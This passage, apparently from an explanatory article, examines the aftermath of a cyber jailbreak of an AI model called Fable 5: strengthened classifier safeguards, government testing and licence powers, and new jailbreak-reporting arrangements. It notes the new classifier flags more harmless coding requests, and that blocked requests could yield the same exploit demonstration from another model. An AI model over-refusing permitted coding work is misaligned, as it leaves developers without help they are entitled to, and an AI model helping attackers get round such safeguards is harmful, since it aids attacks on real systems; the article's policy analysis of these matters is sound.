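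CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's words. Resilient Cyber also writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its announcement. If CAISI really considered the old safeguards strong too, its view hardly supports the idea that Fable 5 had been unsafe to leave online.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders cannot tell whether programmers lose a few answers a month or several a day.

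The repair may bring little security benefit. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon obtained could therefore get it from Opus 4.8, unless that model's safeguards blocked the request. The repair would matter more if the technique could also have uncovered flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

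### What changed afterwards

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and said its staff would work alongside official testers. It also promised to share reports on misuse before publishing them and to join the software flaw clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. It offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Some of these commitments extended testing arrangements that had existed for nearly two years.

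The company also changed how it handles jailbreak reports. It opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began to set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, which should give testers with urgent findings a better chance of reaching someone outside working hours. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promised to begin temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

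Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick, in his letter of 30 June, reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Kessler told the House hearing that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Developers may therefore find it hard to treat that process as entirely voluntary.

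These powers could make developers more careful before a release, but they could also discourage candour. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. Testers may also hesitate to report a modest finding if they think it could get a product used by millions shut down. An Amazon engineer said that employees joked that their company had "snitched", and that some regretted never having had a chance to use Fable 5.
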